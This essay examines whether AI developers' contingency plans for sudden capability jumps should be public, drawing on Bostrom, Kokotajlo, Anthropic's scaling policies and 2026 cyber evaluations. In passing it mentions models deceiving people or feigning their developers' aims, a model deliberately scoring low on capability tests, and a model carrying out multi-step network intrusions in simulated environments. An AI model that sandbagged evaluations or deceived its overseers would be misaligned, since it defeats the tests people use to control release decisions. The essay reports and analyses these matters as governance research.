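# Whether contingency planning for sudden AI capability jumps can be done in the open

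## Why a sudden jump was thought to require secret plans, and what critics object to

The abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly improve along trends that researchers can measure and roughly extrapolate. A sudden capability jump is an improvement much larger or faster than the recent trend led people to expect. A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about what to do if such a jump happens. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for about a decade over how much of their work, and of AI companies' work, should be public, and that argument includes these plans.

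The jump that worries them most would come from AI systems doing AI research. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account, summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, machine intelligence reaches a "crossover" when most of the inputs to its further improvement come from the AI itself. From then on, human researchers no longer set the pace. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a takeoff of months or less counts as fast. (Bostrom's own scale was stricter, with months counting as "moderate" and "fast" kept for a transition that might take only minutes.) *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that Bostrom gave no reason to expect the slowest part of the process to speed up that much. The idea nonetheless has a wider audience than it once did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,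 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a dozen or so universities and institutes.

A sudden jump poses a planning problem even if its probability is unsettled. Governments ordinarily respond to a new technology with hearings, consultations and drafts, which can take longer than a takeoff of a few months. Officials and companies would have to improvise whatever they had not worked out beforehand. This is one reason Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading an understanding of the problem early, so that decision-makers need less time to understand it when they have to act. But early planning produces a document, or at least a group of people who know what it would contain, and somebody must decide who else may know the plan.

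### The case for secrecy

The most developed argument for secrecy is that openness makes the race between developers closer. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers a case in which every developer has the same algorithms and source code. Only computing power and data then separate the competitors, and more of them are near the front. Suppose the leader finds that making its system controllable will take six more months after everything else is finished. A leader far ahead can take that time, but one with close rivals can't do so without being overtaken by someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same problem arises when a safety measure makes the system less effective. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer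 with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

So far this is a case for hiding code and science. Bostrom makes a point in a footnote that comes closer to plans. In one simple model of an AI race, more transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even when it reveals nothing that helps anyone build a better system. A developer that announces its model has reached the danger point also reveals that this point is reachable and that someone is already there.

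A separate worry is that a detailed emergency plan could help someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If a rival or a criminal group stole them, the developer would lose the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. The plan might record where the weights are stored, who can order a shutdown and how long the shutdown takes, which would also be useful to a saboteur.

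Another reason given for secrecy is information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information. A planner preparing hospitals for an AI-designed pathogen may have to describe how someone could make one, and a description detailed enough for planning may also give a reader enough information to make the pathogen.

The last argument is that a few well-informed people who have already agreed on a response can carry it out within hours, and can discuss ugly possibilities without worrying about press coverage. Bostrom reports a related fear among technocrats that wide public engagement with advanced AI would produce more anger than understanding, as they believe it did in Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops.

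Two organisations put part of this reasoning into practice in 2018. One was OpenAI, which published a Charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In the same sentence, OpenAI said it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, a qualification that matters when the passage is cited as an early turn towards secrecy. The Charter also made a contingency plan public. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

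The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on keeping smarter-than-human AI under control, went much further. It announced in its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was looking for basic concepts for describing and directing powerful AI systems, and it could not tell in advance which of them might also help someone build such systems. It compared them to probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. The institute had also noticed that its researchers shied away from ideas they might later regret publishing, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. MIRI expected the policy to have "substantial"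 drawbacks, because recruiting and fundraising would be harder and researchers elsewhere would offer less feedback.

Both organisations were talking about research results. Their reasoning applies to contingency plans only if a plan reveals something comparably dangerous. MIRI's argument rests on the difficulty of predicting where a deep scientific insight will lead five or ten years later. It does not transfer easily to plans, because a decision about who phones whom when a model passes a test has no such hidden consequences.

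By December 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled when it explained its change of strategy. This is only weak evidence against secrecy, because the problem may simply have been too hard. MIRI then put policy and public communication ahead of research, describing its new focus as informing policymakers and the general public (MIRI 2024). It also began to argue in public for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or halt the whole field, if policymakers later decide that they must. This is a contingency plan that needs the consent of governments, which is hard to win if the plan is kept secret.

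### What critics object to

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would feed a race. In April 2025, the group published his *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the main statement of the opposite view. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds one to keep it secret for months while using it to automate its own research, because it fears a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. He guessed that companies already typically took three to nine months to announce a frontier capability after it first existed. If he is right, the public might not hear about a fast takeoff until it was over.

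Kokotajlo's first objection is that secrecy makes mistakes more likely. In a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He recalls that Manhattan Project physicists worried the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, did calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to face arguments with equally high stakes but fewer calculations to settle them.

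Bostrom gives a reason why outside scrutiny should matter more for safety than for performance. Developers get regular, objective feedback on how capable their system is but much less on how safe it is, so they have more room for wishful thinking about safety, which outsiders can help correct. Contingency plans are an extreme case, because a plan for a sudden jump is tested only once, when mistakes would be most dangerous, and critical readers are among the few checks on it before then. Insiders can also be too fearful. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes OpenAI's nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, as "a misplaced worry".

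Kokotajlo says he once underrated the objection that secrecy concentrates power. Even if the secret project succeeds and its AI does exactly what its makers want, they end up with unprecedented power over everyone else. They could use it to seize control of the government, or ask the AI how to avoid standing trial for reckless decisions they made along the way. Krakovna had already reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people feared leaving the creation of AGI, and the choice of its values, to a small group. Altman accepts at least the principle, writing that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. That is hard to reconcile with a secret plan that gives emergency authority to unnamed people.

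Secrecy also reduces trust, which can defeat the purpose of keeping plans secret. Bostrom argues that openness about goals and governance lowers the pressure to compromise safety, because a competitor who expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to race against it. A developer that hides its intentions gives up this benefit. Citizens who first learn of an emergency plan when someone carries it out have little reason to believe it was made to protect them.

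Finally, outsiders can't hold a company to a secret plan. If it privately decides to stop training at a certain point and then carries on, they won't know to object. Kokotajlo therefore wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be wrong and to promise not to do it, backed by reporting rules that a company would have to visibly break to run a secret project. A company could still drop a public promise, but outsiders would see it do so. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment if the developer can reverse it, and Altman reserves the right to change OpenAI's principles, while promising to be transparent about when, how and why.

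The strongest argument for secrecy is that announcements would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo now believes that the race is happening anyway and that rivals will run about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out regardless, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This is a good point about governments with intelligence services, but it is weaker for rival companies, which spy less well and might learn something new from an announcement. Kokotajlo grants that his proposals would let some bad actors find things out sooner, and he is surer of the general argument than of any particular policy. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions under his proposals, though with better-informed critics watching.

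### Hiding the model, publishing the plan

Kokotajlo once thought of openness as a single scale with the release of model weights at one end. He came to favour a compromise that would let the public know what the latest systems can do and how their makers decide, let scientists study the models and criticise the safety case (the developer's argument that it is not endangering people), and keep the weights away from terrorists. Bostrom had laid the groundwork eight years earlier by treating openness as several separate choices and reaching a different conclusion about each.

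| What a developer may be open about | Bostrom's view | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Helpful early, risky near the end | Late openness tightens the race and removes the option to pause |
| Data | Much like science and code | Privacy is an added complication |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if little else leaks with them | Outsiders can contribute work and independent judgement |
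| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may worsen |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Trust grows and the pressure to cut corners falls |

Bostrom says society can get the foresight it needs from openness about capabilities, goals and plans, without technical detail or code. He also thinks it desirable for outsiders to supervise a project's plans and goals. A developer can therefore keep its model secure and still publish its plan. A competitor who reads that the company will halt training after a certain test result learns nothing about how to train the model.

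A usable plan has five parts: the trigger, the evidence that shows someone has met it, the response, the person or body with authority to act, and the weaknesses the plan must cover. For example, one of the rules Kokotajlo suggests for AI companies is that once a company's AI reaches a stated score on certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the company posts a public leaderboard of its best internal results.

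- **Trigger:** the stated score.
- **Evidence:** the test results of models that the company may not have released.
- **Response:** posting the leaderboard.
- **Authority:** Kokotajlo does not name anyone, but a company could give the job to its chief executive or a board committee.
- **Weaknesses:** the ways the rule could fail, for instance if the company puts off running the tests or a model deliberately scores low.

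The company could publish the trigger, the response and the name of the responsible person now. Publishing the evidence is riskier because rivals could learn from it how far ahead the company is, and a full list of weaknesses would help people evade the rule. The arguments for secrecy have some force for these parts of a plan, but how much confidentiality they justify depends on the case.

AI companies have published conditional promises of roughly this form, known as if-then commitments, and governments have begun to write their own plans. The dispute over secrecy is easier to judge by examining these documents than in the abstract. For each one, we can ask which of the five parts the company or government published, which it withheld, from whom and for how long, and whether the plan would still have worked with less withheld.

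## Published if-then commitments by AI developers

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place, or work will pause until they are. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

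### A sample threshold and its safeguards

The threshold is the level of capability at which the promise takes effect. Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire". In his example, someone has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that does catastrophic damage.

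A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is close.

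Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder. In the ideal experiment, novices with access to the model would try to build and release the weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can instead give novices a laboratory task of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play a future AI over a chat service to learn where advice helps most. The usual method in 2024 was simply to ask models questions about biology and chemistry. A model that answers badly is probably far from being a useful weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that it is one.

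Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested preparing harder tests for when models pass the easy ones. A "limit eval" is the hardest test a developer could realistically run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He wanted these tests partly as a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly. If a model does well on them, no practical test could then rule out the danger, so the developer should assume that the model may well have crossed the threshold. He also sketched thresholds for state weapons programmes, persuasion, cyber operations and AI research. The last of these, the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, matters most for a fast takeoff.

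Developers can publish almost all of this without creating an information hazard. The weapons example gives a novice's budget and chance of success, but no pathogen or method. The tests are harder to publish. Karnofsky mentions that researchers can't share the details of some experiments with human experts. Publishing even a harmless test can ruin it, because models may memorise the questions and answers during training, so test designers try to keep both off the public web.

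### Why the promise has to be public

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the general argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, but only if the other side knows about the commitment and believes it. One way to commit is to make a public statement before the talks begin. A government that has told its voters it will never accept less than a certain sum will lose political support if it does, and the other side knows that. Making the commitment public both informs the other side and makes the commitment harder to break.

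An AI company that keeps its promise secret gets neither benefit, and its rivals can't take the promise into account when they decide how fast to go. But publishing the promise may not be enough. A company that can rewrite its policy at a board meeting is still mostly free to back down, although doing so would bring some bad publicity and might drive away employees who believed the promise.

Publishing commitments also lets others copy them. Karnofsky expected companies to try out voluntary commitments for a year or two to find out which were practical, and regulators could then turn those into law. This has partly happened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, 11 other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

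Some benefits of these commitments don't depend on publishing them. A company that expects to reach a threshold in two years can use a private plan to decide how many security engineers to hire. Anthropic reported that its own commitment led several teams to recruit quickly so that the safeguards would be ready in time. A public deadline probably still helps, because managers will find it harder to drop when a product launch needs the same staff.

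### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

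On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) withdrew the unconditional pledge.

Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason, since the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies went on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also wrote that AI was developing too fast to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would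 then be enough.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research make a strong argument that even malicious employees couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and searching the logs for suspicious behaviour, but the company says it can't guarantee on its own that such advanced AI will be safe.

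Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained; it will then delay until it matches their standard. It is not obliged to wait when a careless rival is close behind, which is the race Bostrom warned about.

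Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on how open those competitors are. Anthropic can hardly have strong evidence about a rival's safeguards if the rival keeps them secret, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise's condition is met. If competitors are secretive, the promise could never take effect.

Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he suggested that early commitments could contain an "escape clause" for the case where a company that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. METR had proposed demanding wording, under which a company using the clause would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and would work with governments on limits for every developer, itself included. Anthropic kept a similar provision in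 version 3.0. If it thinks the risk from AI systems like its own is high and goes ahead partly because other developers are doing so, it must publish a report explaining how it compares with them and what it has done to raise public awareness. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public but not as hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. In February 2026, for instance, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to find at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026),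 it finished on 6 October. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and announced the result itself. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes what the company's models can do, which safeguards it has in place, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

### What publication achieved

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. His later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei replied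 by listing decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model. Zvi accepts that they did. These decisions suggest that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but a promise would also let people know in advance which ones to expect.

GovAI defended the change with reservations. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep a commitment it won't follow. That is a good argument if the old promise no longer constrained Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether it did, because Anthropic dropped the promise before the situation it feared arose. GovAI also thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react.

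Some people in online debates about AI risk have proposed a more radical response, the retroactive if-then commitment. They ask what a careful person in 2020 would have listed as grounds for stopping, and want companies to act as if they had signed that list. It might have included an AI model deceiving people or pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so supporters want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They add that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly met a condition.

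Anyone who writes an imagined 2020 list today knows which conditions models have already met, and can choose them to get the desired answer. No company agreed to the list, either. But the proposal does highlight a real problem, since companies can revise their thresholds as models get closer to them. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint that leads only to further testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for stricter safeguards. It reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Each of these changes may have been an improvement, but a critic who disagrees can quote what Anthropic promised in 2023, which is better evidence than a list written in hindsight.

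Anthropic also published the new policy when it dropped the pause pledge, kept the old versions online and explained its reasons, so everyone could see what had changed. Publication did not prevent the change, and nobody outside the company can say whether it delayed or softened the change.

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was a substantial time in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers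 pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants development to go more slowly.

Anthropic had said in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if its policy did not require a pause. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without a standing promise to do so. The delay is less useful for planning, because governments and rivals cannot count on Anthropic doing it again.

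### What Anthropic withholds

Anthropic has published most of its plan, including the thresholds, the planned safeguards and who decides. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on training and release plans. The company mainly withholds evidence about its models and details of its security. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allows it to redact a report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy. The policy sets no date for publishing redacted passages.

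Anthropic has published a good deal about its security, even though these details are the part a thief would most like to read. In October 2024, it described its planned controls in general terms, including a rule that several people must authorise access to model weights and a plan to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It left out the specifics that would help someone get past them. Mathur reported that in November 2026 the company announced it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. By waiting until it had fixed them, the company could reveal the scale of the problem without pointing attackers to vulnerabilities they could still exploit.

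In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction in the public report and trying to give a brief reason for each. But it also stopped guaranteeing the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some information is important for judging the risk but too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. This change weakens a check that Anthropic relies on, since it expects employees to object if the public report leaves out too much.

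Outside reviewers see more than the public does. Anthropic sends them the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the other redactions in the public version are justified. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. But the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review, which may be private.

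METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn this way. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. They also compared the public version of the August Risk Report with the private one. Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". It could not give more detailed estimates because of Anthropic's redactions. (METR did agree that the risk was low, by Zvi's account.)

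This is the evidence that matters most for a sudden capability jump, and the public version gave a misleading impression of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a fair reason to hide the causes, but a weaker reason to hide the rate, because the rate alone wouldn't show a rival how to match it. Knowing the rate might still make a rival race harder, as Bostrom feared. Anthropic could probably have published a more accurate overall figure without revealing the causes.

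### Passing a threshold between tests

A published threshold helps only if the developer tests a model before it reaches that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that we could measure capability on a single scale, that it doubled every four months, and that the developer tested its models every three months. Capability would grow about 1.7-fold between tests (2 to the power of 3/4) and eightfold in a year. A model at a fifth of the threshold in one test would be at about a third of it in the next. But if a year's growth arrived within one three-month interval, the same model would be at 1.6 times the threshold by the next test, and the developer might not know it had crossed the threshold.

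The usual remedy is a safety margin, so that the alarm is raised while a model is still some way below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms), with a test at every fourfold increase. Because the margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one test should still have been below the threshold at the next.

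The table applies a sixfold margin to several invented cases. In each, the model was just below the alarm, at a sixth of the threshold, when the developer last tested it. The last row also assumes that capability grows in step with effective compute.

| Pace of progress (illustrative) | When the developer tests | Growth between tests | Level at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | Every 3 months | 1.7-fold | 28% of the threshold |
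| Doubling every 4 months | Every 6 months | 2.8-fold | 47% |
| Doubling every 2 months | Every 6 months | 8-fold | 133% |
| A year's growth in 3 months | Every 3 months | 8-fold | 133% |
| A year's growth in 3 months | Every month | 2-fold | 33% |
| A year's growth in 3 months | At every fourfold increase | 4-fold | 67% |

At the ordinary pace, the margin works well, and a developer that tests every three months has about seven months left to act after the alarm. In the third case, the margin fails without any dramatic breakthrough. If progress becomes twice as fast, a developer that tests every six months faces the same eightfold growth between tests as one that tests every three months during a sudden jump. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that progress could realistically double in speed, though METR measured something much less tidy than this single scale.

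A larger margin would help, but the developer would have to provide expensive safeguards, or hold models back, long before the models were dangerous. With the ordinary four-month doubling, a sixfold margin triggers the alarm about ten months before a model reaches the threshold, and a sixteenfold margin triggers it sixteen months before. More frequent tests avoid these early alarms, and tying tests to growth instead of the calendar makes them more frequent when progress speeds up. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework went further than Anthropic's policy by calling for tests at every doubling of effective compute.

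Early detection still leaves little time. In the sudden-jump case, a developer that tests monthly has about seven weeks between the alarm and the threshold, and one that tests at every fourfold increase has less than three. Nobody could design, build and check strong new security in that time, so the safeguards would have to be nearly ready beforehand. If a new training method produced the whole jump at once, no testing schedule would detect it partway through, and the developer would have to test each new model before using it for anything important. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, which could provide time for these tests.

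Anthropic's experience suggests that tests are hard to run even when AI progresses at an ordinary pace. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it found that rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew, but a sudden jump would break that assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

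Outsiders could check the 2023 scheme with simple arithmetic because Anthropic had published both the interval between tests and the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number, and version 3.0 of the policy contains no replacement. Readers therefore can't calculate from the current policy how large a capability jump it could withstand.

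## Two jumps in AI cyber capability in 2026

Twice in 2026, a leading developer found that its new model was far better at breaking into computer systems than earlier ones. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the highest cyber level in its published safety policy. It released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with the strongest cyber functions restricted. Both companies told the public while they were still deciding how to handle the jump.

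### How far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend

The most detailed outside evidence on Mythos Preview comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

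The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The researchers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the section with office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

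AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the first success on "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to chance. A developer that tests only the version it is about to launch could miss an improvement like this.

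To compare models over time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in a large collection, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. After a year, the length would be about 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

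Nobody can say how far the two models exceeded AISI's February estimate, because the collection has too few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Either way, they were well ahead of what it had estimated a few months earlier, which makes this a sudden capability jump. AISI had made that estimate internally and published it only in the post that also reported the two models' results. Publishing it earlier would have given outsiders a trend to compare the new results with, at little apparent risk.

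### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services and other organisations whose software much of the internet depends on. Members were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own important systems, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. They could access the model through Anthropic or several large cloud providers, and Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for them and some additional participants. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

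Anthropic published a good deal about a model that most people could not use. The model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, ran to 244 pages. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic also announced that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave technical details for only part of what the model found.

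AI News quotes Newton Cheng, who leads cyber work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as saying that the company did not plan a general release of the model "due to its cybersecurity capabilities". Cheng did not name a threshold that the model had crossed. Outsiders could judge whether restricting the model was sensible, but his explanation gave them no earlier promise to compare the decision with, so it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had followed a plan. His explanation fits what Anthropic said the same month, that it could hold back whenever it saw fit.

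Announcing the model might have made competitors race harder, as Bostrom feared. But AISI's follow-up, published in May, found that GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement a few weeks old, so at least one rival was probably close already. The announcement may still have influenced how hard companies worked on their next models. But keeping Mythos Preview secret would not have prevented others from getting similar abilities for long, and it would have left defenders outside the consortium without a warning.

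### Keeping software flaws secret until they are fixed

Anthropic had a much better reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws. It followed a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under this practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, reports it privately to the company that maintains the browser, which writes a fix (a patch) and sends it to users. She publishes the details only after users have had time to install the patch, or after a deadline. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw while everyone was still exposed, but publishing eventually lets other developers learn from the mistake and gives the company more reason to hurry.

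This secrecy is limited in what it covers, whom it excludes and how long it lasts. The people who can fix a flaw are told immediately, and everyone else knows roughly when it should be disclosed. More than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Preview With Technical Security Findings From Project Glasswing*. Anthropic planned to disclose each withheld flaw within 135 days of reporting it, whereas the redactions in its risk reports have no such deadline.

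The deadline may be difficult to keep when one model finds thousands of flaws at once. People have to write and check the patches, and many programs have few maintainers. If a patch is not ready in time, the finder must either publish a flaw that attackers can still use or keep it secret for longer. Extending the deadline for a particular flaw is reasonable, but a developer that kept doing so would keep flaws secret indefinitely, so the public should at least learn how many deadlines it has missed.

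A flaw remains dangerous after a patch is finished, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repaired. ExploitBench, a public test, measures how well AI models can turn known flaws into exploits, or working ways of using them. Astra scored 100 per cent, though OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. As models get better at this, users will have less time to install a patch safely, so withholding a written description of the flaw will protect them less and installing updates quickly will matter more. AISI puts regular security updates first among the basics for organisations that want to prepare for models like Mythos Preview.

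Secrecy about flaws also hides some of the evidence that a jump has happened. Anthropic acknowledged that disclosed flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what AI can do, because the public sees them months after the model found them. In the meantime, it published totals and a few examples. Outsiders could not confirm the totals, but a developer can partly solve this problem by immediately publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each confidential flaw report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report comes out, anyone can verify that the developer had written it by the time it published the fingerprint.

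AISI avoided this problem by using simulated networks. Its researchers could publish the number of attempts, the average number of steps and the test's limitations without exposing anyone's real system. The public therefore had independent evidence of the jump while the flaws in real systems were still secret.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

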